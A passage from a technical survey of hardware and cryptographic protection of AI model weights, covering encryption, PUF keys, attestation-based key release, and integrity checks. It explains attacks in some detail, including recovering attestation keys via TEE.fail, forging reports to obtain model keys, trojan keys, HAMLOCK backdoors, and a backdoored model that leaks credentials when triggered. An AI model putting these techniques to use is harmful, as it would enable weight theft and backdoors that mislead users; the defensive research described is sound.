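2. While the memory responds, the circuit calculates the pad from the address and a number unique to the model.
3. The encrypted weights arrive, and the circuit applies the pad.
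4. The decrypted weights go into the accelerator's internal memory, which the CPU cannot read.

Before another program uses the accelerator, a separate circuit erases the decrypted weights. Shared memory never contains a readable copy, so the attack on the Jetson would yield only encrypted data. Tessera needs no protected region in main memory, whereas TZ-LLM reserves memory for a whole decrypted model while it runs.

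Naskar has not built the chip. Its main requirement is that the pad be ready before the data, which Naskar tested by measuring how long each takes on existing hardware, with AES running in software.

| Device | Time to calculate the pad | Time for memory to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Intel i9-12900H | 4.2 ns | 71.6 ns |
| Jetson AGX Xavier | 16.8 ns | 43.2 ns |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 12.1 ns | 38.7 ns |

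The main result, that Tessera keeps 98.4% of the memory's speed, is a projection that assumes applying the pad adds two clock cycles to every 128 cycles of data transfer. Under the same model, a design that waited for the data before starting AES would keep only 72% on the Xavier.

Naskar also calculates that encrypting memory in 4 KB pages would multiply memory traffic by up to 32, because the chip would have to fetch a full page to use 128 bytes. Naskar gives AMD's and Intel's memory encryption as examples, but those systems use pages only to mark what to encrypt. They encrypt and decrypt in much smaller units, so the calculation describes a hypothetical design.

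Tessera has no MACs, and Naskar calls this the most important gap to close before the design is ready for use. An attacker could flip chosen bits of the weights undetected. Adding an 8-byte MAC to every 64 bytes would increase memory traffic by 12.5%, far more than the 1.6% overhead that the encryption is supposed to have.

The counter also depends on the physical address, so either the weights must load at the address the developer assumed when encrypting them, or a trusted part of the chip must re-encrypt them on the device.

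### SILK: checks hidden inside the weights

*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the storage for MACs by putting the checks into the weights. It is for models compressed to a few bits per weight. Compression rounds every weight, and the direction of rounding often matters little. For example, a weight of 4.52 normally becomes 5, but storing it as 4 adds almost no error and changes the last bit from 1 to 0.

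SILK imposes 36 conditions on each group of 512 four-bit weights. A condition might require an even number of 1s among the last bits of certain weights, which a secret key selects. If the number is odd, the compression software flips whichever of those bits does the least harm when changed, then adjusts later weights to compensate for the errors.

The positions of the checks must be chosen carefully. In TinyLlama, a small language model, putting them in fixed positions increased perplexity by 29.5%, compared with 0.07% for SILK. Across the 4-bit models tested, SILK's average increase was below 0.4%.

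Each group's check also depends on the groups before it, so an attacker cannot reorder them. An ordinary 16-byte MAC follows every 32 groups (8 KiB) and adds 0.2% to the storage. In its fastest setting, the chip starts calculating with a group once that group and the next have passed their checks. An attacker then has at most about one chance in a billion of getting false weights into the calculation before 64 failed attempts lock the key. Results leave the chip only after the 16-byte MAC has passed.

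Qi and colleagues tested a detailed circuit design of SILK in simulation. Reading all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B took 0.41% longer with SILK than without protection, compared with 1.95% longer for a similar design with separate MACs. SILK's checking circuit needed about 28% more logic than that design's. Together with its memory, the circuit was equivalent in size to 25% of the small accelerator used in the test.

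SILK is slower than an ordinary MAC for each 8 KiB when the chip must wait for several more groups to pass their checks before it starts calculating, though the ordinary MAC needs a 32 KiB buffer instead of 2.5 KiB. Because SILK's checks form a chain, reading 512 bytes from a random place in the weights also means transferring 8.7 times as much data. This rarely matters for a language model's weights, which the chip reads in order.

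The 0.41% figure is for a chip that reads four bytes per clock cycle, or 2.4 GB a second at the 600 MHz used for the area estimates. An H100 reads more than 3,000 GB a second, so a data-centre GPU would need many copies of the circuit working in parallel. Qi and colleagues do not estimate the overhead of those copies. For every new key, the owner also has to repeat the embedding, which takes about twice as long as the compression alone.

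SILK also protects a model's temporary data. The key-value cache, which stores information about earlier tokens, changes with every token, so there is no time to search for harmless bits. Some number formats have two codes for zero, and SILK encodes a check bit by choosing between them. When there are too few zeros, it changes the last bits of selected values. With an 8-bit cache, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 0.4 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

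SILK does not hide the weights, but it provides the checks that Tessera lacks. A chip could decrypt each group of weights as Tessera does and then run SILK's checks, with only 0.2% more data to store. Neither paper tests this combination.

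## Storing keys in chips and releasing them to approved machines

Tessera, SILK and LLA all rely on a secret key inside the chip, and a thief who gets that key can bypass the rest of the design's protections. A phone that must work offline keeps its key permanently. A server can instead receive the key from the model's owner each time it starts, after proving what software it is running. RAND lists hardware-based encryption of weights among its recommended security controls, but the key must then be kept secret instead of the weights.

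### Fused keys and trusted platform modules

A fuse in a chip is a tiny link that a strong current can permanently break. An intact link stands for 0 and a broken one for 1, so 256 fuses can hold a 256-bit key. The key remains stored when the power is off, and wiring can carry it to the decryption circuit without any software reading it. But a chip whose key has leaked cannot get a new one unless the designer left spare fuses. Broken links also leave physical marks, which an attacker who opens the package may be able to read with a microscope.

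A chip can keep one key in fuses, use it to encrypt the others, and store the encrypted keys in ordinary flash memory. LLA's 7,168-bit key would then need only 256 fuses.

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a small security chip, or equivalent firmware in the processor, that stores keys and records which software a computer has started. Before each program starts, the previous one sends the TPM its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The TPM adds the hash m to a register r:

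r_new = H(r_old ‖ m)

H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two values. Software cannot set the register directly, so a changed program leads to a different final value. The owner can seal a key to the expected value, and the TPM then releases the key only if the register matches.

Storing keys in a trusted platform module (TPM) works well for encrypting disks but poorly for protecting model weights, which still need a trusted execution environment (TEE) to isolate them after the TPM releases the key.

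### Keys from manufacturing variation

A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives a key from small differences between chips of the same design, so the chip does not have to store the key. Many PUFs use SRAM, the fast memory inside processors. Each SRAM cell is meant to be symmetrical, but slight imperfections make most cells tend to start at either 0 or 1 when the power comes on. The resulting pattern differs from chip to chip but is nearly the same each time a given chip is turned on.

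*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) compares 37 published PUFs. In the designs that use SRAM start-up values, two chips differed on average in about 43 to 51% of their bits, where 50% is ideal. Repeated readings of one chip differed in up to about 10% of bits. These figures come from separate studies with different test conditions.

Even one wrong bit makes an encryption key useless, so the chip needs a fuzzy extractor, which uses error correction to turn a noisy reading into the same key every time. A simple version stores each key bit as five copies:

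1. At the factory, the chip's response is 01101 and the key bit is 1, or 11111 when copied.
2. The chip combines the two with ⊕ and stores the result, 10010, as helper data. This does not have to be secret.
3. Later, one cell behaves differently and the response is 01001. Combining it with the helper data gives 11011.
4. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip recovers the key bit 1.

The helper data can still reveal information about the key. An attacker who reads 10010 knows that the original response was either 10010 (for a key bit of 0) or 01101 (for a key bit of 1). If the cells were equally likely to start as 0 or 1, the two responses would be equally likely. If each cell has a 70% chance of starting as 1, 01101 is more likely because it has more 1s, and an attacker who guesses that the key bit is 1 will be right 70% of the time. Li and Merchant note that few studies measure how much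 randomness remains after error correction or how much the helper data reveals.

### PUFs on chips already in use

Most PUFs need dedicated circuits, so they can't protect devices that customers already own. Li and Merchant therefore examined software PUFs, which use a chip's existing hardware. The software often has to run a component outside its normal limits, for example by refreshing memory too slowly and recording which bits change.

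| Source of variation | Response time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| SRAM start-up values | milliseconds to seconds | normally available only at start-up |
| SRAM errors at low voltage | about 125 ms | needs control of the voltage |
| Main memory with slow refresh | about 1–6 minutes | too slow for frequent use |
| Main memory under Rowhammer | about 1–2 minutes | ageing, limited randomness |
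| Main memory with shortened timings | about 3–90 ms | needs fine control of timings |
| Flash memory after repeated writes | minutes | slow, wears out the memory |
| Timing errors in processors and other circuits | microseconds | needs safe control of voltage or clock speed |
| Motion sensors | seconds | someone has to move the device |

Speed matters less if the device needs its key only once. SRAM start-up values suit a phone that recovers its key when it boots and keeps it in protected memory. For a key needed while the phone is running, Li and Merchant consider shortened memory timings the most practical memory-based method. PUFs based on circuit timing errors are even faster, but nobody has demonstrated one on an unmodified commercial processor.

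Li and Merchant identify four problems. Manufacturers hide the low-level controls that software PUFs need, often behind closed firmware. Error correction may leave too little randomness for a strong key. Many designs require a restart or take minutes to respond. Researchers often fail to define what the attacker can do.

The last problem is the most serious for protecting weights from a device's owner. Someone who controls the operating system may be able to query the PUF repeatedly, record its responses and alter the helper data. They could presumably obtain the key by running the same steps as the legitimate software. A software PUF can therefore stop someone from copying a model's files to a different phone, but the phone's owner can still steal the model unless a TEE blocks the owner's access to the PUF and the decrypted weights.

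A PUF also can't make a weak lock secure. The attack on the binary neural network's lock recovered most of a PUF-derived key from the model's accuracy, without reading the PUF.

### Releasing a key after attestation

A server that asks a model's owner for the key can use attestation to prove that it will run only approved software. In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), a proposed open standard for this exchange. Pogorelec (2026) describes how it works in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, as does OPAQUE's chief platform officer, Imran Siddique, in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

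First, the model's developer and a custodian, who runs the key-release service, sign a manifest. It identifies the encrypted weights and lists the approved measurements, which are hashes of the software allowed to run the model. It also states what evidence the hardware must supply. When a server wants to run the model, the exchange goes as follows:

1. The server asks the custodian's key broker for a challenge, a new value that the broker accepts only once.
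2. The protected workload creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key, pk, to encrypt a message, but only the workload has the private key that decrypts it.
3. The CPU signs a report that covers the challenge, the workload's measurement and pk. If the policy requires a GPU, the GPU supplies signed evidence too.
4. The broker checks the signatures and traces each certificate back to a chipmaker it trusts. It confirms that the challenge is fresh, that nobody has revoked the certificates and that the measurement is on the approved list.
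5. The broker encrypts the model's key with pk and sends it back. The workload decrypts it, then uses it to decrypt the weights inside the TEE.

The challenge prevents a server from reusing an old report after someone has changed its software. Including pk in the report prevents a relay attack, in which a thief passes the broker's challenge to an honest server and returns that server's genuine report. The thief would receive the model's key encrypted so that only the honest server could decrypt it.

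The broker must also use its own trusted copy of the manifest. Otherwise, a thief could write a manifest that approves their own software, sign it with their own keys and send it with the request.

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar arrangement for customers' own data centres. Each workload runs in its own small virtual machine, and an external key broker releases the model's key after attestation. NVIDIA notes that this arrangement does not protect against flaws in the application or stop the data centre's operator from shutting the workload down.

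An approved measurement shows which software is running, but not that the software is safe. In Siddique's example, an approved program has a function for exporting its weights, and that function would still work after attestation. The owner has to review the program for such functions before approving it.

Attestation also gives customers more parties to trust. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes the AI developer's encrypted service, lists Intel's attestation service and the system that builds the virtual machine's software as trusted, along with the chips and their firmware. Customers can check parts of this, since Cohere makes its builds reproducible and Intel offers a way to verify the attestation service.

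### What WCM's public tests check

WCM includes 91 public tests covering signatures on manifests, decisions about releasing keys, custody of the key while the model runs, and models derived from other models. Siddique reports that OPAQUE's reference software passed all of them, but describes the result as a self-test, not an independent certification.

The tests use made-up CPU reports with test certificates, and they skip cryptographic verification of GPU reports. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python program, with a placeholder instead of a real model key. In Siddique's run, the broker released the placeholder to software with an approved measurement and refused when the measurement changed. This shows that the decision logic works, but customers still have to test the hardware on the machines they plan to use.

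Pogorelec reports that OPAQUE also says it ran the exchange on real hardware, including an NVIDIA H100 and confidential AMD and Intel servers on Microsoft's and Google's clouds. According to OPAQUE, two independent builds of its software gave identical output across 5,948 files. This helps check that nobody tampered with a build, but it doesn't test whether the protocol is secure.

WCM is still a developer preview. OPAQUE acknowledges that a broker cannot distinguish a valid signature made by an approved chip from one made by a thief who has extracted that chip's key.

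### Physical attacks on server memory

In 2025, researchers showed that such a theft was possible with inexpensive equipment. Their attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between a server's memory and its motherboard to give the attacker access to the signals between them. Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

| Attack | Memory type | Equipment cost | What it gave the attacker |
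|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | about $50 | data from SGX, false reports from SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | under $1,000 | an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | keys from SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP |

In the Battering RAM attack, an attacker can record encrypted data from a protected program and replay it into a program they control, which then reads it (Keysight, 2025). AMD's SEV-SNP stores the measurement of a new virtual machine in encrypted memory. The attacker records the encrypted measurement of an approved machine, then substitutes it for the measurement of a backdoored machine while that machine is starting. The processor then signs a report that falsely identifies the altered machine as the approved one, even though the signing key never leaves the chip.

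Keysight, a maker of electronic test equipment, said the DDR4 attacks did not directly apply to DDR5 or to Intel's TDX. Within days, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology published TEE.fail, an attack that worked on both. According to CyberInsider, they tested it on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 EPYC processors.

TEE.fail exploits the way these processors encrypt memory. Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs* explains that they use AES-XTS, which is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Someone watching the memory can tell when a value repeats. Encrypting in counter mode, with a new version number for each write, would hide the repetition.

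The researchers watched the memory while a processor was creating signatures with a standard method called ECDSA. Each signature uses a secret random number k, called a nonce. If z is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public constant, the signature consists of a number r derived from k and a second number

s = k⁻¹(z + rd) mod n

Anyone who learns k can rearrange this to find the private key:

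d = r⁻¹(sk − z) mod n

In a toy example, n = 13, z = 7, r = 3 and s = 12, and the attacker discovers that the nonce k is 4. Then sk − z is 41, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 13. The inverse of 3 is 9, because 3 × 9 = 27 leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 2 by 9 gives 18, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the private key is 5. Real keys are hundreds of bits long, but the same calculation recovers them once the attacker knows one complete nonce.

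On Intel machines, this gave the researchers the provisioning certification key, which certifies the reports a machine issues. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that some of the attestation keys came from fully updated machines that still had trusted status. Installing every security update would therefore not have prevented the theft.

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that TEE.fail takes about three minutes and requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access. Someone who owns the server can easily meet the kernel requirement, but a thief would find it much harder to get physical access to a server in a well-guarded cloud data centre.

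SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD both published advisories. Both companies treat physical attacks on the memory connection as out of scope for their TEEs, so customers cannot count on a software update to fix the problem. A lasting fix would probably require new processors that encrypt repeated data differently each time and detect replayed data.

### What a stolen attestation key can claim

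An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge a report about a machine that doesn't exist. The report can contain the broker's latest challenge, an approved measurement and a temporary public key that the attacker created. The signature is valid, so the broker encrypts the model's key for the attacker. None of the five steps above detects the fraud, because each relies on the attestation key being secret.

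TEE.fail also showed that GPU workloads could run outside any TEE while passing attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing. A forged CPU report was enough to undermine the assurance from the GPU, so a customer or model owner would believe that a workload was protected when it was not.

A thief needs to break only one machine, and it need not be the one meant to run the model. Each processor has its own attestation key, but a broker that accepts any genuine Intel server will accept any of those keys. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home and use it to request models meant for a bank's data centre. The owner can reduce this risk by accepting only specific processors and sending those processors only to guarded buildings.

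The need for physical access helps least when the customer is the suspected thief, because a customer with a model in its own data centre already has that access. Siddique told Pogorelec that existing confidential AI protects the customer from the model, while "WCM protects the model from the customer." Against a customer with physical access, WCM makes theft harder and more clearly deliberate, but it cannot guarantee that the weights stay secret on the processors that the researchers broke.

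### What revocation can and cannot undo

Revocation withdraws a machine's or program's permission to receive keys. A chipmaker can revoke a processor's certificate, and a model's owner can remove a flawed program from the approved list. Either step stops the broker from releasing more keys to that machine or program.

WCM also makes permission expire. The workload must renew it at set intervals or else stop answering requests and erase its key. This lets an owner shut down a model after a licence ends, provided the software runs as specified and has a reliable clock. In the Agentic AI Foundation post, Siddique warns that marking a program "expired" does not by itself prove that it has erased the key from memory. The program also has to remove the decrypted weights.

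Once an attacker has copied the decrypted weights, revocation cannot get them back. Shorter renewal periods make little difference, because copying is fast. Llama-3-8B is about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, and a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection can transfer that in about 13 seconds.

The owner also has to know which key to revoke. A thief who uses a stolen attestation key only a few times may leave no obvious sign, because the reports look genuine. If researchers find a flaw in a whole generation of processors, the owner could reject every processor of that generation, but that would shut out all the honest customers who use one.

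Revocation can still help protect models the owner has not yet released. The owner can encrypt the next version under a new key and withhold that key from suspect machines. This helps less if the new version is a minor update, because a stolen copy of the old one is then almost as good.

### One key for all chips, or one for each

The simplest way to license a model to many chips is to put the same key in all of them. The alternative is to give each chip its own key. The owner can then encrypt the weights once with a model key and encrypt that short key separately for each chip, so customers don't need separate encrypted copies of the model.

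Li and Merchant describe a design by Shao and colleagues based on a physically unclonable function (PUF). The device stores encrypted weights and uses its PUF to turn a masked key from the cloud into the real one. The chip then decrypts the weights in place during the calculation. The design needs a dedicated PUF circuit, so owners cannot add it to existing devices.

The table shows what the owner loses if an attacker extracts the key from a single chip.

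| Consequence | One shared key | Separate keys |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | stolen | stolen |
| Next model | exposed until the owner replaces the key in every chip | safe if the owner excludes the broken chip |
| Honest customers | lose access if the owner withdraws the key | unaffected |
| Finding the source | a leaked key fits every chip | a leaked key identifies the chip |

Separate keys reduce the harm to later models and let the owner exclude one customer without affecting the rest. With a shared key in permanent fuses, the owner might have to replace every chip. Separate keys do not protect the current model, because a thief needs only one decrypted copy.

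LLA is meant to let one key in a chip cover all of the owner's present and future models, so if every chip had the same key, extracting it once would unlock all of those models everywhere. Giving each chip a different key requires only a small change to each copy of a model. With 4,096 numbers per token and 2,048 protected neurons, the owner would change about 8.4 million weights per copy, or 0.1% of an eight-billion-weight model.

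However, LLA's formulas suggest that a thief who extracts one customer's key could use it to find another's. Each customer's copy contains the same rows of weights in a different secret order. With one key, the thief can restore the original order of the rows in that copy, then compare them with the rows in another customer's file to recover that customer's key without touching the second chip. As with matching against a public ancestor, different random signs would not prevent this. Nobody has published a test of this attack, but it needs only the rotation that LLA applies at run time and the two customers' files.

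Since each LLA key also unlocks future models, excluding the first broken chip would not be enough to protect them. It would be safer to give each chip its own permanent key and use it only to encrypt a new LLA key for each model. The thief could still find the LLA keys for the stolen model, but they would not work on the next one.

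## Corrupted chips and altered model files

Designers lock chips so that extra copies made by a foundry won't work without the right key. But with some locks, a dishonest foundry could choose a wrong key that lets the chip work well on most inputs and makes it fail on a few that the foundry has picked. A buyer could load the correct model onto such a chip and have little reason to suspect the chip.

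### Wrong keys that act as backdoors

Xu and three colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology call these trojan keys in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*. In their attack, the foundry has the circuit's design and buys a working chip to learn how the locked parts should behave. It then makes extra chips, writes the trojan key into them and sells them on the grey market, without needing to change the model.

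The attack exploits the rare errors that protect locks such as SARLock from the SAT attack. A wrong key causes errors on very few inputs, and the attacker's choice of key determines which ones.

Suppose the lock sits at the output of one neuron. If f is the neuron's ordinary non-linear function, the locked neuron produces

y = g(f(Σ wᵢxᵢ + b); k)

The function g leaves the neuron's output unchanged if the key is right, but a wrong key makes it return a badly wrong value when that output falls within a narrow range. The position of the range depends on the key. If the neuron's output is usually between 0 and 2 but close to 5 for pictures of cars, a wrong key that places the range near 5 will cause errors mostly on pictures of cars.

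To find such a key, the attacker keeps the weights fixed, labels pictures of the chosen class with wrong answers, and trains only k until the network gives those answers. Xu and colleagues simulated this on three image classifiers, with one locked neuron in each accelerator. The table shows the accuracy loss in percentage points, averaged over two choices of target class.

| Network | Images | Loss on target class | Average loss on other classes |
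|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | handwritten digits | 40 | 1.5 |
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 58 | 2.0 |
| ResNeXt29 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 74 | 1.7 |

A buyer might notice some damage that the averages don't show. One of the MLP's trojan keys, aimed at the digit 1, also lowered accuracy on the digit 9 by 22 points.

The attacker could not control which wrong answer the model gave. When the researchers tried to make the model assign pictures to a particular class, the probability of that class rose by only 1.15 points on average, because the key controls where the error occurs but not how large it is. A trojan key might therefore stop a face recognition system from recognising someone, but it could not reliably make the system mistake that person for a specific other person.

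It is also unclear whether the attack would work on a large generative model. An accelerator uses each circuit for many neurons, so an error in one circuit affects all the neurons that share it. The results for ResNeXt29 stayed the same with up to five neurons on the locked circuit, but a language model would put far more neurons on it. Xu and colleagues expect that this heavier sharing could make trojan keys harder to find but also more flexible. They did not test locks that spread their errors more widely.

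### Whether LLA makes trojan keys harder to find

LLA is a lock of that kind. Random wrong keys made all of its test models unusable, so a foundry that guessed at keys would end up with useless chips. Trojan keys should therefore be much harder to find than with SARLock, although LLA's designers did not test this.

LLA does not rule them out, because a wrong key does less damage the closer it is to the right one. If 2,048 lanes carry an outlier and a key wrongly swaps two lanes with opposite signs, 2,044/2,048 of the outlier's value, or 99.8%, still returns to its proper place. Someone who knows the right key, such as a dishonest employee who writes keys into chips, could look for small changes to it that leave the model seeming to work normally.

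Those changes would be difficult to aim at a chosen subject, because LLA's rotation makes a swap alter the output slightly for almost every token instead of greatly for a few.

### HAMLOCK: a backdoor in two halves

*HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2025) splits a backdoor between the model and the chip. In the altered model, up to three neurons react unusually strongly to a trigger, such as a small red square in a picture, but the model still classifies the picture correctly. A hardware Trojan in the chip detects the reaction and changes the final answer.

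Inspecting the model alone misses this attack, even if the inspector knows the trigger, because the model gives the right answer on any uncompromised chip. Current backdoor detection methods did not flag the altered models, even though nothing had been done specifically to evade them. On the compromised hardware, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer for 100% of images containing the trigger in three standard collections (handwritten digits, traffic signs and CIFAR-10) and for nearly all of them in the much larger ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed.

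Amgain and colleagues consider two kinds of victim. One downloads an altered model from a public repository and sends it to a dishonest manufacturer, which builds it into a device. The other trains a clean model, but the manufacturer alters it before installing it. The second victim may never inspect the model again because they trained it themselves.

The Trojan added as little as 0.01% to the chip's area and power use. The researchers call it undetectable because they judged two detection methods impractical, testing the circuit's logic and measuring physical traces such as power use, but they ran neither. A customer who tests the finished device will see a wrong answer only if the tests happen to include the trigger, and the Trojan could even stay inactive for months before it responds to one.

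The attack applies to chips built for particular small devices, and Amgain and colleagues exclude general-purpose GPUs. All four collections are for image classification, so the results do not show how well a similar backdoor would work in a language model. The researchers also acknowledge that such attacks on AI accelerators have not been widely reported.

HAMLOCK needs altered weights. In an ordinary backdoored model, the researchers found no single neuron that clearly separated triggered pictures from the rest, so a small circuit would have had nothing reliable to detect. Ensuring that the device held the original weights would therefore remove half of the backdoor. But the manufacturer may control how the weights are loaded, and Amgain and colleagues consider it practically impossible to verify them afterwards.

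### What a signature on a model file proves

Detecting an altered file is much easier before it reaches the chip. The publisher calculates the file's hash, signs the hash with a private key sk, and releases the signature s with the model:

s = Sign(sk, H(file))

The customer recalculates the hash and uses the publisher's public key to check that s matches it. If even one bit of the weights has changed, the check fails. A large model usually comes in many files, so the publisher can list all their hashes in one document and sign that.

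A valid signature proves that the files are the ones the holder of the private key signed, but not that they are safe. Someone who steals the private key can sign altered weights, and an honest publisher can unknowingly sign a model that learned a backdoor from its training data. The customer also has to get the public key from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who replaces both the model and the public key can make the check succeed.

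In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published guidance for companies that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scovetta (2026) announced it for Microsoft in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise customers to establish where a model came from before testing how it behaves. They argue that "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves," according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. If a model has no signature, they advise customers to record its integrity as an open risk.

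Two recent experiments support putting provenance first. ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. When the model ran in OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI, a trigger in its input caused it to hand over a project's credentials. Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters, in a built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. Ordinary tests would probably miss either backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger. A signature check would show that the file was not the original publisher's.

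Customers often have good reasons to fine-tune a model, merge it with another or compress it. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that each of these changes can weaken the model's safeguards without reducing its performance on tasks. Each also creates a new file that the publisher's signature does not cover. The customer therefore has to test the new version, and sign it with its own key if it wants to detect later changes.

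The customer should also verify the signature before opening the file, because many model files use Pickle, a format that can run a program hidden in the file as soon as someone loads it. Help Net Security also quotes F5 Labs researchers, who warn that a repository's own scans do not guarantee that a file is safe.

Behavioural tests are still useful after a customer knows which model they have. In December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other companies. The tools find weaknesses in models and measure whether fixes work. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, now uses the two companies' list of risks in its safety rankings.

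### Changing the weights after they load

An attacker can change a model's weights in memory even when the file on disk is correct. Besides flipping bits with Rowhammer, the attacker can go through the small computers that manage a server, as the security company Eclypsium demonstrated on an NVIDIA computing platform in October 2026.

Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, a report by CNN, says that researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A model on tampered hardware also told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user saw no sign of it.

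The attacker generally needs network access to either a data processing unit (DPU), which handles data traffic in a data centre, or a baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets administrators manage a server remotely. Certain security settings also have to be off. From the DPU, an attacker can read and change the machine's memory directly.

An NVIDIA spokesperson quoted by Scripps News said that strong memory access protections can block the attack and that the scenarios contained nothing new to the industry. Two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN found them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks. A confidential virtual machine should therefore protect weights in its own memory from a hostile DPU.

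BMCs are particularly concerning because they often run outside the usual security monitoring. NVIDIA warns that an attacker who takes over a BMC can gain lasting access to every system the BMC controls, in ways that may be impossible to detect. In the summer of 2026, the researcher HD Moore disclosed several BMC vulnerabilities that attackers could use to get into the systems that Eclypsium attacked.

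Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. Eclypsium sells integrity checks for AI infrastructure and announced that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for startups (Eclypsium, 2025). Its *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents the demonstration as a joint project with NVIDIA, which had announced a security platform against hardware attacks a month earlier. The experts' reviews are reasonable grounds for accepting that the attack works under the stated conditions, but they do not show how many data centres leave the necessary settings off.

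### AttestLLM: checking a model while it runs

*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the weights repeatedly during use to stop resellers and others from replacing the language model that a manufacturer installed on a device. The manufacturer hides a device-specific watermark in the weights, rather than cryptographically signing the model file, and the device's trusted execution environment (TEE) checks for the watermark.

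The manufacturer prepares each model as follows:

1. It chooses a secret string of bits, with an average of 20 bits per layer. Layers whose outputs have higher peaks receive fewer bits, because changing them is more likely to harm the model.
2. It runs 64 secret sample texts through the model and saves the numbers that enter each layer.
3. It trains each layer so that a secret matrix turns the layer's output on these samples into the layer's bits.
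4. It encrypts the saved inputs and the matrices, and stores them on the device.

A layer's share of the bits is inversely proportional to its peak. If two layers have peaks of 10 and 40 and there are 40 bits to divide, the layers receive 32 and 8. For layer i, the training in step 3 minimises

L = |WMᵢ(M′ᵢ(Aᵢ₋₁)) − Bᵢ| + α‖M′ᵢ − Mᵢ‖²

Here Aᵢ₋₁ is the saved input, M′ᵢ the marked layer, WMᵢ the secret matrix and Bᵢ the layer's bits. The loss increases as the output moves away from the correct bits and as the weights move away from those of the original layer, Mᵢ. The constant α sets the balance between the two.

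The manufacturer trains the watermark before compressing the weights to four or eight bits and again after, because the rounding damages it. When Zhang and colleagues marked a 4-bit Llama 3 1B only before compression, one layer in eight failed its check.

The device then checks the model while it generates text:

1. After every 100 tokens, the TEE picks between two and six layers at random, depending on the model.
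2. The ordinary operating system copies those layers into memory that the TEE can read.
3. The TEE runs each layer on its saved inputs and compares the resulting bits with the signature.
4. If any bit is wrong, the device blocks the model and resets.

Saving the inputs lets the TEE test a layer without running the ones before it, so it needs only 512 MB of memory.

### AttestLLM's results

Zhang and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Phi-4 families, with 1 to 15 billion weights, on an Arm processor with 16 GB of memory. Every layer of the marked models passed the watermark check, while every layer of the unmarked models failed it, although 55 to 81% of their bits matched by chance. The watermark increased perplexity by an average of 0.62% in the 4-bit models and 0.07% in the 8-bit ones.

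AttestLLM's checks made each token take 9.3% longer with 4-bit models and 8.3% longer with 8-bit models, and used about 7% more energy. AttestLLM compares this with running the whole model inside the TEE a piece at a time, which added 473% and 626% to the time. Once an answer had begun, TZ-LLM slowed the model less than AttestLLM's checks did, and it also hid the weights.

Because the TEE checks only a few layers at a time, an attacker may escape for a while. If the model has N layers, the attacker has altered t of them, and the TEE picks k in each of r checks, the chance of escaping every check is

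P = [C(N − t, k) / C(N, k)]ʳ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k layers from N. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers, and the TEE checks four at a time. An attacker who alters four layers has a 61% chance of escaping one check but only a 0.7% chance of escaping ten, which is the number in a conversation of 1,000 tokens.

An attacker who alters only one layer is much more likely to escape detection. The same formula gives an 89% chance of escaping one check and 31% of escaping ten. Even when a check succeeds, the altered model has already produced up to 100 tokens.

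In the only attack they measured, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-bit Llama 3 8B on other data. When they changed four layers, those four failed verification, and when they changed the whole model, all 32 layers did. They did not test attacks that forge the watermark or interfere with the TEE, but argued that the secret inputs and the hypervisor would prevent them. They also assumed that the operating system is trustworthy, which is hard to guarantee on a device that a dishonest reseller has handled.

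Fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, but a single flipped bit could damage the model without changing any watermark bit on the sample texts. The paper does not test this. The TEE already receives a full copy of each layer it checks, so it could detect any change by comparing an ordinary hash of the layer with a stored value. This would not require altering the model. Zhang and colleagues do not compare AttestLLM with this simpler method.

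### Which changes each check can catch

These checks differ mainly in when they take place. In a load-time check, trusted code compares the weights' hash with an approved value as the weights enter protected memory, so it can detect changes made to the file between download and running.

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signature, after download | files altered since the publisher signed them | later changes, and backdoors already in the signed model |
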